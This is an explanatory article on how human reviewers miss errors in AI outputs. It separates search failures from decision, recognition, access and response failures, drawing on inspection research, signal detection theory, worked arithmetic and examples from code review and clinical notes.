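# Search failures and decision failures in human review of AI outputs: how to tell them apart and what reduces each

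## Two ways to miss an error

People who review the work of AI systems sometimes approve work that contains an error. Researchers who study how people inspect things such as factory parts, X-ray images and airport luggage divide these misses into two kinds. In a search failure, the reviewer never examined the part of the output or source that would have revealed the error. In a decision failure, the reviewer examined that part but judged it acceptable.

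Suppose an AI system writes a twelve-page report on a company and states on page nine that revenue grew from 40 million to 50 million dollars, an increase of 20 percent. The correct figure is 25 percent, and the report has no other errors. Two reviewers, Ines and Tom, both approve it. Ines read the first six pages closely, glanced at the remaining headings and signed. Tom checked the percentage on page nine, but he divided the extra 10 million by 50 million instead of 40 million, got 20 percent and moved on. Ines made a search failure and Tom made a decision failure, but someone who sees only their signed copies can't tell which reviewer made which.

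Neither reviewer reported the figure, so each scored a miss. Reporting it would have been a hit. The hit rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer reports. If Tom had flagged the profit margin on page four, which was correct, he would have raised a false alarm, which is a correct item reported as an error. False alarms also take up time, since somebody must go back and check a correct figure.

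Reading a wrong figure doesn't always count as examining it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief, with figures taken from three companies' filings. One checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads only the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst may well have read every line, but this is still a search failure, because the errors could not be detected from the draft alone and the analyst never opened the filings. Tom's case is different because the two revenue numbers were in the same sentence as the wrong percentage, so he had all the information he needed in front of him.

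### Telling wrong from right, and being ready to say so

A reviewer who examines an error can still pass it for either of two reasons, which signal detection theory, a standard account of how people distinguish signal from noise, separates. In this theory, every figure in the report raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong figures tend to raise more than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity (written d′ and read "d-prime") is how well a reviewer tells wrong figures from correct ones, regardless of how readily they report errors. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer requires before reporting an error. A reviewer who lowers the criterion will report more of the real errors but also more of the correct figures, so catching more errors without raising more false alarms requires better sensitivity.

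Two inspectors in a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), illustrate the difference. Twelve experienced airline inspectors searched test panels for cracks around rivets. The panels had 117 cracks in known places and 382 sites without cracks. Inspector 6 found 73 cracks and marked 40 sound sites, while Inspector 7 found 69 and marked 2. In the video recordings that the researchers could analyze, Inspector 6 reported every rivet he stopped to look at, cracked or sound, so his criterion for reporting was about as low as possible. Inspector 7 reported all the cracked rivets he stopped at and none of the sound ones. Part of the contrast may come from what a mark meant, since inspectors often marked a spot to request an instrument check rather than to give a final verdict.

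A single accuracy score doesn't show any of this. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that studies of decision-support tools usually measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, neither of which shows whether a tool's design has shifted the user's threshold for accepting evidence. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the same distinction between how well people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and how readily they accept advice regardless of its quality. In its model, a tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. For someone reviewing a good system, the tendency that improves average results also lets the occasional wrong figure through.

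Sensitivity and criterion both describe judgements, so neither applies to page nine, which Ines never judged. Skipped pages distort both measures when they are calculated over whole documents. A reviewer who reads only half of a report will record few hits and few false alarms, and those totals may match those of a colleague who read all of it but flagged errors only on strong evidence.

### How often trained inspectors miss

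Inspection research has always found that human checkers make mistakes. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that inspectors at their best get about one item in a thousand wrong, and only in very simple accept-or-reject tasks. In most inspection tasks, which are more complex, they typically get 20 to 30 percent wrong. Misses are much more common than false alarms.

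See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports a large experiment with results close to that range. In it, 82 working inspectors examined 140 nuclear weapons parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85 percent of the defective items, against an industry average of 80 percent, so about one in seven got through. They also rejected 35 percent of the good parts, which See considers unusually high for visual inspection and a trade-off for the high detection rate. That detection rate was probably due partly to a low criterion for rejecting parts, not only to sensitivity to defects.

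The aircraft inspectors did worse, and their results varied widely. The weakest of the twelve found 22 of the 117 cracks (19 percent) and the best found 77 (66 percent). Many of these cracks were very small, so the results reveal little about danger to passengers, and the FAA researchers warn against using them to judge it. A finding from the same inspectors' work on a real Boeing 737 is harder to explain by crack size. The written instructions for one job included a drawing of where a crack was likely, and the aircraft had a crack at exactly that spot. Five inspectors found it and seven did not. The researchers attributed the misses partly to poor use of the instructions.

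All of these people were professional inspectors looking for defects they could name in advance. Someone reviewing an AI-written report often has no list of errors to look for, so the factory figures don't show whether that person misses more or less than 20 percent.

### Where the distinction came from

The two-stage account comes from the glass industry. Colin Drury, an industrial engineer at the University at Buffalo, presented it in a conference paper in October 1973 and then in a journal article in 1975, both titled *Inspection of Sheet Materials*. An inspector of flat glass has to find small faults in a large sheet and then decide whether each one is bad enough to matter. Drury tested the two abilities in separate experiments. In one, inspectors had to locate known defects in sheets of glass. In the other, they didn't have to search, but looked straight at a small round dot and decided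 whether it was above or below the required standard. Drury used both sets of results to set the parameters of a combined model, then used the model to predict how inspectors would perform in the factory.

Drury later extended the scheme to airport security, listing five steps: set-up, presentation of the item, search, decision and response. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger explain that search and decision get most of the attention because they depend on the individual inspector's abilities and because most errors occur there.

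Chest radiology developed a similar division using eye tracking. Radiologists miss some cancers that are visible in the image, and a record of their eye movements can show whether they ever looked at the spot. In a study published in 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, and sorted the misses into three groups, which Wu and Wolfe (2019) describe in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*. A miss was a search failure if the reader's eyes never landed on the nodule. It was a decision failure if they rested there for a long time or kept coming back, and the reader still did not report it. The third group, recognition failure, falls between these: the reader looked at the nodule too briefly to have weighed it, and moved on with no sign of having noticed anything. About 30 percent of the misses were search failures, 25 percent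 were recognition failures and 45 percent were decision failures.

Recognition failure doesn't fit neatly into either category. If Ines had turned to page nine and glanced at the sentence for half a second, it would be unclear whether she had examined it. The FAA researchers worked from video, without eye tracking, and recorded a decision only when an inspector paused noticeably at a rivet and moved his head or flashlight for another view. They therefore counted it as a search failure when an inspector glanced at a crack and moved on. By the same rule, search would account for 55 percent of the radiologists' misses instead of 30. Shares of search and decision failures from different fields are thus hard to compare without knowing how each study distinguished the two.

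Recent work on human oversight of AI uses the same ideas. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat spotting inaccurate or unfair outputs as a signal detection problem. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set three conditions for successful monitoring: overseers must have the right information available, detect the relevant cues in it, and interpret those cues correctly. Detection and interpretation correspond roughly to search and decision. Availability comes before both. If the second analyst's employer had not given access to the filings, even a diligent search would not have found the wrong figures.

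### Why the remedy depends on the stage

The distinction matters in practice largely because extra time mainly reduces search failures. When inspectors get longer to look, their performance usually climbs steeply at first and then levels off. Ghylin and colleagues link the climb to search and the plateau to decision. During the climb, inspectors are still examining more of the item, so their misses are mostly search failures. Once performance levels off, they have seen what there is to see, and the remaining misses are wrong decisions about what they saw. The match is approximate, since weighing evidence also takes time, but it fits the example well. With another half hour, Ines would probably reach page nine, while Tom would most likely divide by 50 again because he doesn't know which number to divide by. A lesson on percentages would correct Tom's error but wouldn't help Ines, who already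 knows how to work them out.

Two more of the aircraft inspectors, Inspector 2 and Inspector 5, were almost equally good at searching, and stopped at 49 and 48 percent of the cracked rivets. Inspector 5 then judged all of those rivets correctly, but Inspector 2 dismissed more than half of the ones they had stopped at. A manager who saw only the final scores, 20 and 48 percent, might well have told Inspector 2 to slow down and look harder. The FAA researchers concluded that all the inspectors they could analyze needed help with search and only a few, especially Inspector 2, needed help with decisions. They add that search and decisions require quite different training techniques.

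The model of checking that Lijo uses has no decision stage. The chance of finding a defect rises towards certainty as checking time grows, so every miss is a search failure and more time always helps. This may be close to the truth for some reviewers. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked nine figures per brief against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafting system erred ten times less often than it really did, it checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5 percent of briefs, up from none. All of the loss came from reduced effort. But copying a number from a filing involves an easy decision, and the reviewer was a machine. A person who checks a legal argument or a dosage could open every source and still reach the wrong conclusion.

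Extra time can also do harm. See and colleagues note that too little time leads to missed defects and too much leads to false alarms, so a manager who extends the deadline to fix a decision failure may get the same misses and more needless queries.

Asking reviewers what they looked at is probably not a reliable way to tell which failure occurred. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked.

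### What reviewing AI outputs involves

Much of this review work today involves three kinds of AI output, and in each the evidence of an error may lie outside the text under review. A programmer reviewing a code change normally sees the lines the AI added and removed, but the function those lines break may be in a file the change never touched. A clinician who signs an AI-drafted note has to compare it with what happened in the consultation, including anything the note leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on such notes, cites a five-country study by Bergman and colleagues in which clinicians found errors in 6.2 percent of the notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 percent of the same notes. Some of that gap may be false alarms by the automated reviewer, and we can't tell from the percentages whether the clinicians overlooked the remaining errors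 or saw them and thought them harmless. A reader of a sourced answer has to open the sources. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists checked AI-written reviews of research papers. One scientist found that a comment about the number 281 was correct according to the paper's main text, but then opened a supplementary figure that gave the number as 69,281.

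## The two-stage model and its arithmetic

Call the chance that a reviewer's search reaches an error S, and the chance that the reviewer then judges it to be an error D. The two-stage model is a single multiplication:

hit rate = S × D

A reviewer with S = 0.78 and D = 0.80 reports about 62 percent of all errors (S × D). Search failures account for another 22 percent (1 − S), and decision failures for about 16 percent (S × (1 − D)). Because the two chances multiply, improving one stage raises the hit rate more when the other is strong. Raising coverage (S) by ten points adds eight points to the hit rate if D is 0.80, but only three if D is 0.30.

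### How coverage grows with time

Suppose a report contains N figures, one of them wrong, and the reviewer picks which figure to check next at random, without keeping track of those already checked. Each check has a 1/N chance of landing on the wrong figure, so the chance that k checks all miss it is (1 − 1/N)^k, which is close to exp(−k/N) unless N is small. If a check takes g seconds, then t seconds allow t/g checks, and the formula for random search follows:

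S = 1 − exp(−t/τ), where τ = N × g

The constant τ (tau) is the average time a random search takes to reach the error. With twenty figures to check at three seconds each, τ is 60 seconds. S is 63 percent after one τ, 86 percent after two and 95 percent after three. S rises more slowly over time because the reviewer increasingly rechecks figures they have already seen.

A systematic reviewer checks each figure once, in order. Coverage therefore rises linearly with time, S = t/τ, and reaches 100 percent when t = τ. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) treats random search as the lower bound on what real inspectors achieve and systematic search as the upper bound.

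The table shows both strategies for τ = 60 seconds and D = 0.80.

| Review time | S, random | Hit rate, random | S, systematic | Hit rate, systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 60 seconds | 0.63 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 90 seconds | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 180 seconds | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The random searcher reaches a hit rate of 0.62 in the first 90 seconds and gains only 0.14 in the next 90. Neither reviewer's hit rate can exceed 0.80, the value of D, however long they search. How long a reviewer should search depends on how valuable their time is and how much harm a miss does.

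Reviewers also spend time weighing what they find, so Koller, Drury and Schwaninger (2009), in *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening*, subtract a fixed non-search time from t before applying the exponential. They fitted this version to the response times of 193 airport screeners. On average, it accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the timing of hits and 91 percent for false alarms. Ghylin and colleagues had earlier averaged about 80 percent with a larger group.

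These fits support the shape of the curve but are weak evidence about S and D. Any cumulative curve rises and levels off, so a close fit is fairly easy to get. Koller and colleagues also set the plateau equal to each screener's overall hit rate, which already includes any threats the screener never reached.

### What happens once the reviewer is looking

Signal detection theory supplies D. In its simplest version, the overlapping ranges of suspicion for correct and wrong figures are two normal curves of the same width, and the criterion is a threshold on that scale. D is the share of examined wrong figures that pass the threshold, and F is the share of examined correct figures that do. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion are:

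d′ = z(D) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(D) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, is zero when the reviewer's threshold is halfway between them and positive when the reviewer requires more evidence than the halfway point.

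Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example from a face-memory test. One participant correctly calls 84 percent of the old faces "old" and wrongly calls 16 percent of the new ones "old". For another participant, the figures are 98 and 50 percent. The first gets 84 percent of all answers right and the second 74 percent, but their memories are about equally good, because the formulas give a d′ of 2.0 for the first and 2.05 for the second. Their criteria are 0 and about −1, so the second participant says "old" much more readily.

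If the reviewer in the table, whose D is 0.80, has an F of 0.10, then d′ is about 2.1 and c is about 0.2. If the reviewer becomes more willing to report, so that F rises to 0.25 while d′ stays the same, D rises to about 0.93, which also raises the ceiling on the hit rate.

False alarms also depend on search, since a reviewer can't wrongly report a figure without reaching it. The chance of a false alarm on each correct figure is S × F. If 19 of the 20 figures are correct and F is 0.10, the random searcher raises about 1.5 false alarms in 90 seconds and 1.8 in 180 seconds.

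When reviewers can only approve or reject a whole report, a rejection doesn't show that they found the error. After 90 seconds, the same reviewer has a 78 percent chance of having raised at least one false alarm, so they will reject about 92 percent of reports that contain an error but find the error in only 62 percent. Medical imaging researchers avoid this problem by asking readers where the fault is. The scoring method in *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (2026) credits a detection only if the reader also marks the right place. Detections in the product formula should be counted the same way.

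### Why totals cannot separate the stages

Even with correct scoring, whole outputs yield only a hit rate, equal to S × D, and a false-alarm rate, equal to S × F. These two rates are not enough to determine the three unknowns S, D and F. Suppose Ines, who tends to stop early, and Tom, who tends to misjudge what he reads, each review a batch of reports with 100 wrong figures and 1,000 correct ones.

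| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures reached | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong figures reported | 54 | 54 |
| Correct figures reached | 600 | 900 |
| Correct figures reported | 36 | 36 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| d′ on the figures they reached | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| d′ calculated from the totals | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Their manager sees 54 hits and 36 false alarms from each. If both had time to reach every figure, Ines would report 90 of the wrong ones and Tom 60. If they instead searched as before but learned to judge perfectly, those numbers would be reversed. From the totals, the manager can conclude only that S and D are each at least 0.54, because neither can exceed 1.

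Separating the stages takes another kind of measurement. The most direct is a cued test, which shows the reviewer where to look and so measures D alone. Another possibility is to ask reviewers how confident they are in each verdict. DeCarlo (2002), in *Signal Detection Theory With Finite Mixture Distributions*, worked out how this could reveal lapses of attention in memory tests. In his model, a person who paid no attention to a word when it was first shown later answers as if the word were new. If λ is the share of words that got attention, then:

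hit rate = λ × D + (1 − λ) × F

This differs from S × D because a person who missed the word can still say "old" by mistake and score a hit, much as a reviewer can reject a faulty report for the wrong reason. DeCarlo fitted the model to confidence ratings from an experiment that showed words for 50 to 400 milliseconds. The estimated share of words people attended to rose from 0.31 at 100 milliseconds to 0.69 at 400. At 400 milliseconds, sensitivity (d′) was 1.49 for attended words. A standard model without lapses gave 1.07, so ignoring lapses made people look worse at telling old words from new.

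But the standard model fitted the same ratings nearly as well by assuming that familiarity varied more among old words than among new ones. Confidence ratings alone therefore can't show whether a reviewer skipped some errors or found some much harder to judge than others.

The same ambiguity affects d′ in baggage screening. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked professional screeners to work normally on some bags and, on others, to pass a bag only if they recognized every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 who rejected more bags as a result, hits on familiar threats rose from 79 to 90 percent and false alarms from 9 to 25 percent. A change of criterion should leave d′ alone, but it fell from 2.25 to 2.01. The researchers recommend checking any such result with a second measure:

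d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Setting s to 1 gives d′. A value below 1 allows targets to vary more than harmless items, and with s = 0.6 sensitivity barely changed (2.03 and 2.08). Sterchi and colleagues suggest that some threats are harder to recognize than others. DeCarlo's lapses would produce a similar pattern, so part of the pattern could also come from threats that screeners never examined.

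### Measuring the stages separately

Drury's study of flat glass, *Inspection of Sheet Materials*, avoided the identification problem by estimating S from the search experiment and D from the separate experiment with the dot. Predicting factory performance from those values is a harder test of the model than fitting S and D to the factory's results, because fitted values can match a hit rate even when both are wrong. The task also suited the model unusually well, because judging whether a dot is too large takes one comparison, and a dot in the laboratory is much like a dot on the production line.

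In 1978 Drury applied the model to factory inspection in *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control*. Factories that inspect a sample from each batch need to allow for inspectors' mistakes, and planners usually assumed a constant error rate. Drury pointed out that the rate changes with the quality of the incoming goods, the complexity of the item and the type of fault, and he replaced the constant with the search-and-decision model. He reported that laboratory and field data supported the model.

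A later experiment, *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001), tested whether people use the two stages well together. It first worked out the best settings for a task that combined search and decision, and found that the best choice for one stage did not depend on the other. This is partly because, once a reviewer is looking at a figure, the right threshold depends on how likely the figure is to be wrong and how serious each mistake would be, not on how long the figure took to find.

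Ten people then did the task. They adjusted their criterion when the probabilities and costs changed, and they stopped after a whole number of scans, as the model recommends. But they often used simpler rules. Some always stopped after one scan, and some accepted or rejected every possible defect they found. Rejecting everything gives a D of 1 and an F of 1, so the person's judgement adds nothing. Ten people are too few to show how common these habits are, but the experiment suggests that a person who can do each stage alone may still do the two together badly.

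### When the stages affect each other

The product formula is true by definition if D covers only the errors the reviewer reached. Independence matters when someone measures D in one setting and uses it in another, or expects extra time to raise S while D stays the same.

The baggage experiment offers some support for it. The stricter instruction changed the screeners' verdicts but did not significantly change how often the eye tracker recorded a look at the threat. For familiar threats, the rate was 71 percent under normal instructions and 74 percent under strict ones. For new threats, it was 74 and 73 percent. The evidence is modest, since only 18 people produced usable eye-tracking data. Under the strict instruction, screeners also reported 90 percent of familiar threats, though the tracker recorded a look at only 74 percent, so they must have noticed some threats without a recorded look.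 The S in the formula is therefore not the same as the share of errors that an eye tracker registers.

The instruction did increase the average time for a correct decision on a harmless bag, from 6.8 seconds to 11.2. Under a deadline, slower decisions would leave less time to search, so a change meant to improve judgement could reduce coverage. For example, if a reviewer with 90 seconds and a τ of 60 spends 30 of those seconds weighing doubtful figures, S falls from 0.78 to 0.63.

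Independence can also fail because some errors are easier to find or judge than others. Suppose half the errors in a batch are easy to find and judge, with S and D both 0.90, and the other half are hard to find and judge, with both at 0.30. The true hit rate is 45 percent, but multiplying the average S by the average D (0.60 × 0.60) gives 36 percent. If instead the errors that are easy to find are hard to judge, and those that are hard to find are easy to judge, the true rate is 27 percent, and the 36 percent estimate is too high.

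Something like this second case occurs in medical images. In *Foveated Model Observers for Visual Search in 3D Medical Images* (2020), people looked for tiny calcium specks and larger masses. They detected the specks more easily than the masses when they knew where to look, but this advantage disappeared when they had to search a three-dimensional image. A reviewer's D for specks, measured with the location given, would poorly predict how many specks that reviewer finds. The remedy is to estimate S and D separately for each kind of error before combining the results.

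Longer outputs can lower the hit rate even when the reviewer examines everything. *The psychophysics of visual search* argues that signal detection theory can explain some effects that researchers had attributed to limits on search. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2.1 and wants no more than a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm in any report. With five correct figures to check, the reviewer can use a threshold that catches 53 percent of errors. With 20, the threshold has to be higher, and the share caught falls to 33 percent. S is 1 in both cases, so the drop doesn't come from skipped pages, though a manager might think it does.

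### Whether search has a memory

The exponential curve depends on the reviewer forgetting what has already been checked. One well-known experiment seemed to support this, because people searched for a letter as efficiently when all the letters changed places several times a second as when they stayed put. *In search of remembrance* repeated the test with larger displays and found that the shuffling did slow people down.

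Eye movements also suggest that people remember where they have searched. If people avoid places they have checked, the chance of finding the target with the next glance should rise as fewer places remain, whereas without memory it would stay constant. *Visual Search has Memory* (2001) found that it rises. People did look at some items again, but many of these second looks were at the target, which suggests that they remembered which items they had not yet identified properly. This also slightly violates independence, since searchers return to an item when their decision about it is unfinished.

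However, *How Much Memory Does Oculomotor Search Have?* estimated that this memory covers only the last three or four items. Repeat looks are an imperfect measure of it because most happen right after the eyes leave an item, too soon for the person to have forgotten it, as *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* points out.

Results from whole tasks differ on whether people search systematically or randomly. *Human performance in sampling inspection* (1979) found that 60 students who worked at their own pace stopped much as a systematic searcher would. Clarke, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Human search for a target on a textured background*, found search consistent with a random process. Ghylin and colleagues note that the random curve usually fits inspection data well.

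A NASA study suggests how an orderly search could produce such a curve. In *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, three people looked for a single dark pixel along a horizon. All three people's results were compatible with a model in which people sweep the whole area, sometimes look straight at the target without noticing it, and then sweep again. A model of search with no memory failed to explain the results of two of them. For those two, the estimated chance of noticing the target when looking at it was 70 percent, so one sweep would find 70 percent of targets, two would find 91 percent and three 97 percent. This is close to the flattening curve of random search.

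The study also shows that in a search with no memory, a large area examined perfectly and a small area examined carelessly produce the same distribution of search times. A long τ may therefore mean either that there is a lot to check or that the reviewer often looks without noticing.

The exponential curve understates coverage for a reviewer who works systematically. The error is greatest when there is time for exactly one full pass, because S is then 1 and the curve gives 0.63. More time after that helps only if a second pass catches things the first one missed. Random search gives every page the same chance of being checked, but a systematic reader who stops early leaves all the later pages unexamined. Ines read half the report and stopped after page six, so S for the wrong percentage on page nine was close to zero.

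## Defining the stages for text, code and sourced answers

Calculating S requires counting the errors a reviewer reached. This is simple when inspecting a sheet of glass, because each scratch is in one place and the inspector either looks there or doesn't. Many errors in AI outputs aren't in one place. A contradiction lies in two passages, each of which may look fine alone, and a missing fact isn't anywhere in the output. Before measuring anything, someone has to decide what a reviewer must have seen for each error to count as examined.

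### The five inspection functions

Drury's five steps for airport security also apply to industrial inspection, where he calls the first two "initiate" and "access" instead of "set-up" and "presentation". An earlier FAA report gives examples from aircraft inspection, and each has a counterpart in reviewing AI output.

| Function | Aircraft inspector | Reviewer of an AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Initiate | Gets the work card and reads which area to cover | Gets the output and the original request, and learns what would count as wrong |
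| Access | Finds the area and gets into position | Opens the files, sources or recordings that the check requires |
| Search | Moves the eyes across the area and stops at any sign of damage | Goes through the claims or lines of code and stops at any that may be wrong |
| Decision | Compares the sign with remembered standards | Compares the claim or line with the evidence |
| Response | Marks the defect and writes it up, or goes back to searching | Reports or corrects the error, or goes back to searching |

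AviationPros' *Is the Glass Half Empty or Half Full?* classifies initiate, access and response as manual tasks, separate from the cognitive ones. This fits aircraft inspection, where access may mean removing seats and opening hatches. Access is partly cognitive when checking a sourced report, because the reviewer has to know that a filing exists, and for which year, before opening it. Auditing is closer to this kind of checking, and Drury later asked whether treating audits as inspections of systems rather than objects could improve them.

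Access should be a separate stage for the same reason that Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework separates the availability of cues from their detection. A cue counts as available only if it arrives in time, and more careful reading won't help if a log arrives a day late. When the log is on the screen but the display is confusing, the problem is detection. The framework also counts cues fragmented across systems as an availability problem, which blurs the line somewhat. A workable test is whether the reviewer could have opened the material during the review.

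At the other end of the sequence, a reviewer may notice an error and not report it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 80 developers reviewed code with an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker alter a database command by typing into an input field. Of the 28 who didn't report it, 13 identified it after the researchers told them the code contained a vulnerability. Some of them said they had noticed it the first time but weren't confident it was a problem.

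These developers made decision failures, because their suspicion fell short of their criterion for reporting. In a response failure, the reviewer concludes that the item is wrong but still lets it through. Gaube and colleagues list several possible causes, including a lack of authority, unwillingness to act and the effort or cost of intervening. When they applied their framework to a hiring system with two overseers, they saw a risk that responsibility would be diffused between the overseers. If response failures occur, the hit rate becomes S × D × R, where R is the share of recognized errors that the reviewer reports. Leaving out R means blaming the reviewer's judgement for what may be a problem of authority or workload.

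### What the reviewer must have seen

The minimum evidence for an error is the smallest set of passages, from the output and any sources, that would let a competent reader show that the output is wrong. Search ends when the reviewer has seen every passage in the set.

| Error | Minimum evidence | Search ends when the reviewer has | A decision failure looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement visible on the page | The statement and anything beside it needed to check it | Read the statement and those details | Tom reads both revenue figures and accepts 20 percent |
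| Contradiction between distant passages | Both passages | Read the second of the two | The reviewer sees two staff totals and assumes they are for different years |
| Claim that needs an outside source | The claim and the passage in the source that settles it | Found that passage | The reviewer reads the passage and thinks it supports the claim |
| Omission | The missing fact, and the places in the output where it belongs | Seen the fact and looked in those places | The reviewer sees that a lawsuit is missing and wrongly thinks it too minor to include |

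Wrong statements on the page are the closest equivalent to scratches on glass, but a reader may see one and barely react to it. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they viewed AI-written text. Their brain responses to false words differed from their responses to accurate ones only when they recognized the falsehood. A reader who misses a visible error may therefore never have doubted it, so raters shouldn't expect every miss to look like a deliberate decision.

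When the relevant passages are far apart, whether a miss counts as a search failure or a decision failure can depend on how much evidence a reviewer needs to recognize the error. *Less is More* (2022) describes a developer who missed the use of MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can quickly break, because they expected another part of the software to configure it. If MD5 is unacceptable wherever it appears, that line was enough evidence and the miss was a decision failure. If another file could legitimately have replaced MD5, the developer needed to open that file, and the miss was a search failure. The developer's behavior is the same either way, so whoever defines the required evidence should do so before seeing any results.

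Claims that need an outside source involve two searches. First, the reviewer chooses which claims to verify. A twelve-page report may contain sixty checkable claims, and a reviewer with time to verify ten leaves fifty unverified, even after reading every sentence. Second, the reviewer searches each opened source for the passage that settles the claim. If a reviewer checks half the claims and finds the right passage for 80 percent of those, S is 0.40. With a D of 0.90, the hit rate is 36 percent. A manager who knows only which sources the reviewer opened would put S at 0.50 and D at 0.72, mistaking part of the search failure for poor judgement.

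The second search can also stop too early. Woodcock (2014) found in *Model of safety inspection* that amusement-ride inspectors dealt with uncertainty partly by searching for "permissive sources", presumably ones that would let them pass the item. A reviewer who stops at the first supportive sentence in a filing could miss a correction twenty pages later.

An invented reference has no passage to find, so the minimum evidence is a failed search of an index that should list the work. A failed search doesn't prove that the reference was invented. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of references that match no known publication, doesn't count them all as AI inventions, because citation and matching errors produced such references before language models existed. A reviewer who gets no results and assumes a typing error may be right, but if the work doesn't exist, that assumption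 is a decision failure.

Reviewers often limit their search on purpose. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced programmers carry out 25 code reviews. Some reviews covered the whole change, but others covered only certain aspects or sections, or stayed superficial. One programmer trusted the automated tests when a change was very large. An error missed because the reviewer limited the search is still a search failure, even if that choice was sensible, because the label describes only what the reviewer saw.

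### A code example

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. Some of the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds.

A reviewer could discover this defect by comparing the requirement to subtract refunds with either the code that calculates the total or the result of a test that includes a refund. If the test has a charge of 30 dollars and a refund of 30 dollars, the total should be zero, but the faulty code returns 30. A test with a cancelled charge would not reveal the defect.

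Suppose three reviewers approve this code. The first only tests a cancelled charge and never reads the code, which is a search failure. The second runs the refund test, sees 30 and thinks it is correct, which is a decision failure. The third realizes the total should be zero but, because the deadline has passed, approves the code anyway, which is a response failure.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced 71 attempts at tasks with hidden defects through similar stages. In five attempts, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize what it meant, and in four they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. Most of the other unresolved attempts ended before the participant had produced any evidence of the defect. But the researchers relied largely on messages, tests and other logged actions, and the code was open in the editor throughout, so some participants may have read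 the faulty lines and seen nothing wrong. Under the minimum-evidence rule, those misses would be decision failures.

### A clinical-note example

Suppose a patient tells a doctor by phone that penicillin gives her a rash. An AI system drafts the note and leaves the allergy section blank. A colleague who did not hear the call reads the whole note and approves it without opening the transcript. This is a search failure, because nothing in the note shows that a fact is missing.

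Now suppose the same note's treatment plan recommends avoiding penicillin because of the rash. The blank allergy section and the plan are together enough to reveal the problem, so the colleague has seen the minimum evidence and the miss is no longer a search failure. Surviving mentions like this are common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* started with accurate notes and mapped 1,791 facts in them, of which 574 (32 percent) appeared in more than one place. Anyone defining the evidence for an omission should therefore check the rest of the output for traces of the missing fact.

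The same paper describes AI-drafted notes that recorded a physical examination during a telephone consultation, which is impossible. If the note shows that the consultation was by telephone, a reviewer can catch the error without the transcript. Otherwise, the reviewer needs the transcript or the appointment record.

The doctor who took the call is harder to classify, because she heard about the rash but may have forgotten it by the time she signs. The simplest rule is to count only evidence that a reviewer sees during the review. Under this rule, if the note contains no sign of the allergy, her miss is a search failure, and rereading the transcript could have prevented it.

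### A coding scheme for two raters

For each known error, someone writes down before the review what is wrong, what standard makes it wrong, and every set of evidence sufficient to reveal it. This evidence should come from the original source, not from a reference answer, which can differ from the source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared clinicians' reference notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

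For each error that the reviewer did not report, two raters then work separately through these questions and stop at the first one that gives a code:

1. Could the reviewer have opened everything in at least one set of evidence? If not, code an access failure.
2. Did the reviewer have everything in at least one set in view during the review? If not, code a search failure. Note whether they never chose the claim, never opened the source or never found the passage.
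3. Is there any sign that they weighed the evidence, such as a pause, a second look, a calculation or a comment? If not, code a recognition failure.
4. Did they conclude that the item was wrong? If not, code a decision failure. If so, code a response failure.

Raters should code a question as "unclear" if the records don't contain enough evidence to answer it. They should never infer the answer from the miss itself, for example by assuming that a reviewer who missed an obvious error can't have looked at it. They also shouldn't treat the lack of a recorded pause as evidence if the records could not have captured one.

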